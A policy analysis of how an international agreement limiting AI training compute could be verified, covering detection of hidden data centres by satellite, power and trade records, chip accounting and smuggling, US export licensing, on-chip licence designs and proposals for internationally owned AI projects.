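Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in a July 2026 study that finding undeclared chips and data centres is the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. For each verification task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the threshold below which the available methods stop working. At a declared site, inspectors monitor every chip individually, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but still possible. If the instruments leave doubts, someone can cut the power to the whole building,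 just as the parties can halt chip production if tracking fails. There is no such fallback for a building nobody has found. As hidden sites get smaller, they also give off fewer signs and look like more of the ordinary buildings around them.

### Satellites, aircraft and heat

A state can photograph a rival's territory by satellite without permission, so satellite imagery is the natural first tool for finding undeclared data centres. Data centres are recognisable in the images mainly by their cooling equipment, because chips turn practically all their electricity into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres but draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and it usually removes the heat with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building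 is unusual.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

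They acknowledge that their figure rests on one test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. A real search would also have to deal with false alarms. A program that scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though this is probably an undercount.

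The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, is more cautious. It focuses on sites of at least 50–100 MW, and warns that even these may look too generic to find without already knowing where they are. By that standard, the smallest site an open search could practically find would hold at least 50,000 H100s. Epoch AI's researchers, who map data centres from public sources, expect some sites to be too obscure to appear in any news report or database. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they add that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

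Satellites are most useful during construction. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, so regular images could expose a large one long before it started a 29-day training run. FAS followed a 100 MW project at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from cleared ground to roof, and found that the developer had declared the steel structure complete months before it was. Images of an unfinished floor may also show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Satellites would not give this early warning if a state put its chips in an existing building.

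Once a site is running, observers can estimate its size only roughly from the outside. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

Thermal infrared cameras might help find undeclared data centres by showing warm roofs, chillers and substations. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres apart. FAS leaves the use of such images to future research and gives no minimum size for a detectable site. Many factories also produce heat, so a warm site would not necessarily be a data centre.

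Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures than satellites. In 2025, photographs from a flight over Colossus showed 35 gas turbines at a site with permits for 15. But a state can close its airspace, and one that can hide a large data centre can probably also keep foreign aircraft away.

### Electricity, trade records and informants

Data centres use electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night, unlike most offices and shops. A power company would notice a constant 10 MW load but could not tell from its size whether the customer was training AI, smelting metal or making paper. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW. A 1 MW load resembles that of a large hospital or a cold store, and a 0.1 MW load cannot be distinguished from those of millions of other businesses. Inspectors would also need the power companies' cooperation,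 and a site with its own generators might not appear in their records. Electricity data are therefore most useful for checking a building that already looks suspicious.

Customs and sales records track chips rather than buildings, so they can reveal undeclared chips at sites of any size if the discrepancy in the records is large enough. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 107,000 H100s, or fewer once the rest of each server is included. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't show where the chips are. Small diversions are even harder to detect. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by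 the end of 2025, a range so wide that another 10,000 would not noticeably change it.

Informants can reveal a site of any size, though fewer people know about a small one. If each person who knows about a project had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 300 people would have a 78% chance of exposure within the year, and a project with 30 people would have a 14% chance. The 0.5% figure is illustrative, and a police state could make it far lower. A large staff does not guarantee exposure, as Iraq's bomb programme showed.

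Koopmanschap and Barten also consider intercepted communications and sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. The heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster, which leaves little for an outsider to intercept. Vibration sensors might confirm that an underground site is active, but someone would first have to place them nearby.

### Challenge inspections and the limits of each method

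Under an agreement that requires parties to declare their clusters, a challenge inspection can prove a suspected violation as soon as inspectors see the undeclared chips. Inspectors inside the building would easily recognise even a hundred H100s.

Inspectors would find it hard to choose which buildings to enter. At 100 challenge visits a year, they would need roughly 3 to 13 years to visit every known data centre above 10 MW. Visiting the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW would take 100 to 300 years, and these counts leave out buildings that nobody has identified as data centres. A hundred visits a year is also a lot to expect, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have demanded a challenge visit in almost 30 years.

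| Method | Smallest site it finds reliably if nobody hides it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10 MW (10,000 H100s), or at least 50 MW in an open search by FAS's standard | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Thermal infrared | Not established | Other industries also produce heat |
| Aircraft and drones | 10 MW, occasionally 1 MW | Needs access to airspace |
| Electricity records | Between 10 and 100 MW | Needs help from power companies |
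| Customs and sales records | No minimum | Shows missing chips, without their location |
| Informants | No minimum | Fewer people know about small sites |
| Challenge inspections | Any size | Needs an address |

Deliberate concealment makes detection even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They are very uncertain about this range, partly because intelligence agencies may have better methods than public research reveals.

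How much this matters depends on the agreement's compute threshold. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 29 days for 10²⁵ and three days for 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷, at least against single sites. They would do very little to enforce the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in a month.

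### Counting the missing chips

Even if inspectors cannot find every building, they can estimate how many chips the missing ones might contain. The calculation resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips located − chips confirmed destroyed.

Public data do not yet allow this calculation, because only about 15% of the chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore start from the 15.7 million chips, out of 20.2 million, that have a known owner. They treat the million or so that might remain untraced after further work as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. (The 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare owners, and not physical chips.)

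A million H100s in one place could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. But they would draw about 1,000 MW, more than three times the published capacity of Colossus, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting the site. A violator would more plausibly spread the chips over a hundred sites of 10,000 each, or a thousand sites of 1,000. Slow connections between the sites would waste some of the computing power, but even if they wasted nine-tenths of it, the run would finish in 29 days.

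The figure of one million could be too high or too low. It covers the whole world and must include many chips with small, honest owners, so no single state could gather them all. But a known owner can also hide chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most frontier AI developers use chips that belong to someone else. If a government persuaded a cloud company to move 100,000 of its chips to a secret building, they would still count as traced in the ownership data.

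The ownership figures are also financial estimates, because there is no public register of chip serial numbers. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. An error of 5% in the 15.7 million would be 785,000 chips, more than three quarters of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

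The world's total AI computing power is growing quickly. In January 2026, Epoch AI put it at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A few companies own most of it, which helps inspectors. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle a combined 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could cover much of the world's compute by auditing these five companies, but they could more easily miss hidden chips among the remaining owners, for whom Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, but these don't show where the chips are.

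### The Plan A estimates

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China put AI chips in data centres that both can audit. The plan assumes that both governments will cheat if they can. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, the group expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in huge data centres, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to the rest. The group calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

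Their detailed estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. Under those conditions, they give an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could hide without leaving unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million. Their median is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000.

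Plan A assumes much better tracing than researchers can manage now. A million missing chips would be about 5% of today's stock, over three times the share that Plan A leaves hidden. Two governments with access to company records should do better than outsiders working from financial reports, but nobody has tried this.

The estimate of more than a decade and the three-day run use different definitions of success. With 500,000 H100s, the covert project could exceed a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. In Plan A's scenario, the danger is that the project overtakes lawful AI, which has about half of the world's compute for research, or 200 times as much as the covert project. The plan also expands lawful computing while holding back improvements in algorithms, because a secret team can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. An agreement that froze frontier training would lose much of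 this protection, because the covert project would be catching up with AI that was no longer advancing.

The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project in this scenario would both escape detection and advance fast enough, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. It says it remains substantially uncertain and that its team members had different intuitions. One reader objected that China might want to slow the United States down, and so could gain by signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project never won. This objection weakens the claim that nobody would try, but doesn't affect the estimate of success.

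One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant clusters much less useful. Others replied that the plan includes serious attempts to slow such research, and one estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that estimate is badly wrong, a covert project might succeed in far less than a decade. Keeping such an algorithm secret between the two governments would not solve the problem, because each could run it without the other's knowledge.

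### What control of chip production adds

Controlling the chip plants can stop the hidden stock of chips from growing, but it does not reveal chips that have already left the plants. If the world made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and 1% went missing, violators would gain another 100,000 each year, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors would then have to keep searching indefinitely, whereas one search would be enough if no more chips went missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret plants could not supply the missing chips today, because plants that make frontier chips are too large and complex to build covertly.

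A fixed stock of hidden chips also becomes less useful over time. Suppose a state hides a million H100s and a tenth of those still working fail each year. After five years, it would have about 590,000 left. If the world's stock meanwhile grew from 20 million to 200 million, the state's share would fall from 5% to 0.3%, making it much harder to overtake lawful developers. But the remaining chips could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five days, so the decline would do little to stop the state from exceeding a fixed limit on training compute.

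Production controls therefore need to start early, preferably before the parties finish negotiating. Plan A's estimate assumes the violator has a year to divert chips, and talks on a real treaty could easily last longer. During the talks, manufacturers could begin recording the serial number, buyer and destination of every chip they sell, which would leave inspectors fewer chips to search for when the treaty took effect. For the millions already sold, inspectors would have to rely on whatever records the sellers and owners had kept.

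## Licensing the production, sale and use of AI chips

Manufacturers could keep such records voluntarily, but a buyer with something to hide could refuse to answer their questions. A licensor can make the answers a condition of the sale, so its records exist before any violation. It can also require buyers to admit inspectors, and it can withhold the next shipment as a punishment, which is much milder than using force. The United States already licenses exports of AI chips, which provides some evidence of how well these powers work.

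### American licences for sales to China

The US Commerce Department has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. Officials normally refused licences for China until January 2026, when they began considering applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). They still don't allow sales of the more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips.

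The H200 licences capped shipments to China at half the quantity that went to American customers for domestic use. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and the chips incurred a 25% tariff on their way through the country. American officials therefore knew the buyers in advance and approved ten companies. But none of the conditions that Financial Express lists limited what the buyers could compute. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. An H200 has roughly the same computing power as an H100, so 10,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

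Withholding chips is also a weak threat against a buyer who is willing to do without them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. It stopped shipping them in November without saying why. China had already largely refused the deliveries, as a Georgetown University researcher explained in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission from Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese processors.

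Congress may soon restrict the department's discretion. Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but these measures were not yet law. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. An early version would also have let Congress stop an individual licence by joint resolution, according to *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (Roll Call, 2026).

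### Licences for rented computing power

A licence that covers only the sale of chips leaves Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips if the supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at about 750 H100s. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 38 days on that many chips, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year.

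The rule covers how operators use chips as well as where the chips go. If a data centre abroad starts renting its existing chips to a restricted customer, it needs a licence for them from that point on (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Suppliers must keep records of data centres' checks on who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), so the refusal alone can stop the sale.

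The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they report every month. The department said it might impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion.

Customers can split their computing among providers, as Ansari points out, and could try to stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer who ran one job across several sites might still exceed the limit, but officials would first have to discover the link. Operators that already serve restricted customers also have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), and three consecutive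 29-day runs would fit into that period.

The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A court might therefore decide that the department has no power to license rentals.

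### Checking where a chip is

The second of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. It would let the Commerce Department choose among methods including inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. The version a House committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, and it allowed officials to accept some existing business practices, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

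The committee's text allows "periodic on-site audits". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound for small stocks. It is weaker for large ones, because moving 10,000 installed chips would take longer and more people would see it. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

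Signals from the chip could allow more frequent checks. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × response time ÷ 2.

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives an answer within 2 milliseconds of sending a query, the chip is no more than about 200 km away. An answer from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer. A quick answer is therefore good evidence of location, as long as nobody has copied the chip's key. A slow answer might only mean a poor connection, so the licensor would have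 to investigate.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him, though not in writing, that they could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chip locations for government audits, Eastland reports. Software may be enough for cooperative customers, but a smuggler could disconnect the chips or try to alter the software.

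### Smuggling and prosecutions

Export licensing appears not to have prevented large-scale smuggling of chips into China. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days.

Prosecutions show how smuggling works and, if the charges are true, give a minimum for its scale. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The only precise figure for the chips' value, $2.5 billion, calls for caution because it comes from a Russian state outlet, in Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At $30,000 each, that sum would buy about 83,000 H100s, or fewer if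 it includes the rest of each server. A case of that size would account for at most 29% of Epoch AI's low estimate and 5% of its high one.

In a November 2025 indictment, prosecutors accused three Chinese nationals of sending chips to China by a different route, through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks that each handled transactions worth more than $100 million, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Together they would have moved at least $800 million of goods, but the number of unreported networks is unknown.

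A bill from Rounds would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. This could be valuable because smuggling requires false paperwork, and the people who prepare it could report it. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. That would be quick for a criminal case, but a 29-day training run could finish before the investigation opened.

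Evidence of smuggling may also appear in the finished models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The developers could have rented the chips abroad, so the patterns do not prove smuggling. Such evidence is also available only after training, and only if the developer publishes the weights.

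The American enforcement record is an unfair measure of what a treaty could do, because Commerce officials enforce the rules against buyers whose own governments have not agreed to them, and in places where American inspectors have few rights. Under a treaty, the importing country's customs officers would at least have a legal duty to help. But China would be very unlikely to help expose its own secret project, so the American record is more relevant to violations by governments than to those by ordinary criminals.

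### Allied licences and Pax Silica

The United States cannot control the supply chain alone, because several of the chokepoints are in other countries. The Netherlands and Japan license exports by their own makers of chipmaking machinery. US rules of October 2023 extended controls on such machinery, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese controls, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

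These controls still allow substantial trade. ASML told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China. The third bill before Congress, the Match Act, would direct American officials to negotiate tighter limits with allies and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. It would also require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines. This would give Washington some influence over the immersion machines already in China, because lithography machines need spare parts and expert maintenance. A chip supplier loses most of its influence on delivery, since chips need neither.

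Pax Silica, which the United States announced in 2025, is the closest thing to a bloc organised around the AI supply chain. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members in June, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) noted in the same month that the group had so far relied on declarations of principle. The group also planned a scheme, Pax Pass, which would check cargo and speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. The scheme is meant to make trade easier, but its records could also help a chip registry.

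Ten members of Pax Silica signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), it proposes working groups on topics such as supply-chain cooperation and security. It also reaffirms cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own licences. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not sign. Pax Silica's American founder, Jacob Helberg, has said that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". The group could someday coordinate licences, but it currently has no power to verify what its members do with their chips.

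### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning export controls into a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only certified countries could import advanced chips, and a country that failed certification could regain access by correcting the problem.

Belfield describes four phases. In the first, every advanced chip would receive an identity number, and a registry would record each transfer from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. In the second phase, each holder would sign for the chips it received. If a chip went missing, the last holder on record would be responsible, so companies would have a reason to check their customers. Random audits would test the registry. The third phase would add location checks and other controls to the chips.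 Members would not deny chips to countries outside the system until the fourth phase.

The order is practical because the first two phases need no new hardware and would be useful even if the negotiations failed. They would also have made the smuggling estimates less uncertain. But a registry only records what its members report, so a smuggler who bought chips through a shell company would appear in it as a legitimate owner until an auditor visited and found the chips gone.

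Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would give buyers an incentive to smuggle chips, train models with less computing power and develop their own chips. In 2024 he thought that diversion was small and insignificant, but that is hard to maintain after Epoch AI's estimate. He also expects complaints that the agreement would divide the world into countries that are allowed advanced chips and countries that are not, as critics say of the nuclear treaty. He argues that it would be less hostile to China than a complete ban. That argument was stronger before the United States began licensing H200s, though it still applies to Blackwell chips.

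### The draft agreement of 2025

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days after the treaty takes effect to register its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and, where necessary, move them to declared sites. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, with updates at least every 90 days.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains the choice of 16 H100s partly by training time. Using fast, low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which training needs permission, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it is banned. Few private individuals own that many chips. The draft also counts chips in different places as one cluster if they share a fast network or work on the same job, so that nobody can avoid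 registration by dividing a cluster among several rooms.

The limit protects less well against further training of existing models. Many models trained before the agreement would already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can copy those with public weights. The draft therefore bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. The draft allows for a lower limit of perhaps eight H100s, but it already expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

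The draft treaty would provide for monitoring chip plants and let the United States and China cap the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no member could build up a large stock and then withdraw. Permission to buy chips from members would normally be given to other members and refused to outsiders. The United States and China would both have to agree to each sale of chipmaking machinery, because a machine can produce chips for many years after a country leaves the treaty.

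The first 120 days would be dangerous because a state with 100,000 undeclared H100s could complete four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before its first register was due. The draft suggests that negotiators could set earlier deadlines for larger sites, such as ten days for those with more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. This would cover most of the world's computing power sooner, but would also give states more time to hide smaller clusters.

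### Licences that the chip enforces

The licences described so far depend on someone discovering a violation and stopping the next sale. An on-chip licence could also stop chips the violator already has. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which each chip has an allowance of computing that decreases as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the chip would generate a random number and send it to the issuer. The issuer would sign the number together with a new allowance, and the chip would check the signature against a key stored in its circuits. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

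This kind of allowance is harder to exploit than a fixed renewal date, because a faster chip uses up its allowance sooner. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips needs 10²¹ operations from each chip. If each renewal allowed 10²⁰ operations, an H100 would use it up in about three days, and the issuer would have nine chances to refuse during the run. But chips that answer customers' questions would use up their allowances too, so the issuer would still need inspectors or logs to decide which renewals to refuse.

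Petrie's design would place about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each able to stop part of its work. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, though each would be physically exposed. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. A third would adapt the counters already in Nvidia's chips. It would be the cheapest option but the easiest for a hostile owner to defeat.

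None of these is ready to enforce a treaty. Ansari cites a low technological readiness rating for on-chip mechanisms, and researchers had no working prototypes of them.

| Failure | Chips affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An owner physically disables the licence check | One at a time | Those chips can run without permission |
| Someone copies a chip's own secret key | One at a time | Another device can answer location checks for it |
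| Someone finds a flaw in the design | Every chip of that type | All of them may be able to run without permission |
| Someone steals the issuer's signing key | Every chip that accepts the key | The thief can license any of them |
| The issuer loses its key or stops work | Every chip that needs the key | All of them stop when their allowances run out |

Physical tampering is slow. If altering a chip took ten hours, altering 100,000 would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 technicians. A stolen signing key would work on all of them immediately. In Petrie's design, the key for checking signatures is in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This stops the chip's owner from changing the key, but it would also stop the issuer from replacing it if the matching signing key were stolen. Designers could include spare keys from the start, but there would then be more keys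 to guard.

The chips could instead require two signatures, for example from the United States and China. A thief would then need both keys. But either country could refuse to sign and so stop every such chip in the world, including those in the other's hospitals and banks. Each would probably want a guaranteed minimum allowance for essential services, and a violator could try to divert that allowance too.

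### Old chips and Chinese chips

On-chip licences would not affect chips that lack the mechanism unless someone modified them. According to the paper that proposes the draft treaty, technicians could do this in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were, but hidden chips would remain unmodified. The new rule on rented computing power covers old chips, but only where the operator fears losing access to future American chips.

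China's own chip production limits foreign licensors' control even more. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Some analysts gave much higher figures. Even if Kessler was right and each chip had only half the computing power of an H100, a year's output could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Chinese output has probably grown since, because the country has a large stock of immersion lithography machines and Beijing is pressing companies to buy domestic chips.

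American licences can still slow China's chip industry by restricting its access to machines, parts and memory. But the US government cannot use them to learn where Huawei's chips go or what they compute, because it has no records of sales between Chinese companies. Foreign inspectors could find this out only with China's consent. The draft treaty would obtain that consent by requiring China to admit monitors to its plants in return for monitors at American ones.

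### Licences from a bloc and from an international body

A bloc can begin licensing without its rival's agreement, as the United States did in 2022. It can also act quickly, since the officials who suspect a buyer can refuse the licence themselves. But every refusal gives the rival another reason to build its own chip industry, which gradually weakens the chokepoint. The Vanguard USA reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures in response to the rule on rented computing power.

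Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. The allied agency's licences could reassure members about one another and about the countries that buy from them, but they would not reassure China. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that Helberg presented Pax Silica as an American alternative to a United Nations initiative. That would make it an awkward basis for an agency that China would need to see as impartial.

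An international licensor would need the power to refuse the United States as well. Under the draft treaty's rule on machinery, China could apparently block a delivery from ASML to an Intel factory in Arizona, and the United States could block one to SMIC in Shanghai. The Netherlands would initially have no vote on either. Taiwan could not easily join as a state, so the draft suggests copying the existing agreement with the IAEA and the United States under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections.

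Withholding chips would be a real sanction even against the United States, because Nvidia owns no fabs and depends on Taiwanese packaging and mostly Korean memory. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection. If an international body told them to stop supplying Nvidia, their governments would have to choose between obeying it and obeying their main ally.

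## International ownership of chip plants and computing clusters

An international body that owned the chip plants could stop a shipment without asking Taiwan or South Korea, because its own managers would decide which orders to fill. But the plants would still be in Taiwan and South Korea, and either government could send in the police if it disliked a decision. Host governments could do the same at large data centres. Anyone proposing international ownership therefore has to decide where the plants and data centres would be located, as well as who would own them.

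### Joint laboratories and pooled computing power

Joint AI projects often borrow the name of CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to the discussion under *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label "CERN for AI". Some would test models, others would give Europe more computing power, and others would build frontier models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the label for a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies, possibly across several sites. Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized economies could pool enough existing and planned compute to produce their own frontier models.

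For verification, a joint project matters mainly if it comes with a ban on rivals.

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the strictest ban as part of a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. MAGIC would own its laboratory and the chips inside it, but chips elsewhere would stay with their current owners. Member governments would keep a directory of chips, restrict exports to countries that stayed out, and order cloud companies to block training runs above the threshold. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving those first models safe. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would accept the ban or what laws would enforce it.

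The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would concentrate most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites, starting with the largest existing training centres. AI research above a compute threshold would be legal only at these sites. Countries would use the organisation's models on its chips for approved purposes and regain control of more chips as trust grew.

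The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a smaller group in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, but the ban would not bind other countries. Non-members that stopped frontier training anyway would receive cheap access to the models, a share of the equity, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with any country that continued.

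MacAskill models his proposed AI project on Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat under an interim agreement in 1964, with votes in proportion to investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. The AI project would also begin with an interim treaty, which members would replace within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat shows that a dominant country may later accept a smaller share of the votes, though a country that controlled the first AGI might see much less reason to do so.

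His project would also contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The member states would legally own the chips, but a company's engineers would decide from hour to hour what the chips did.

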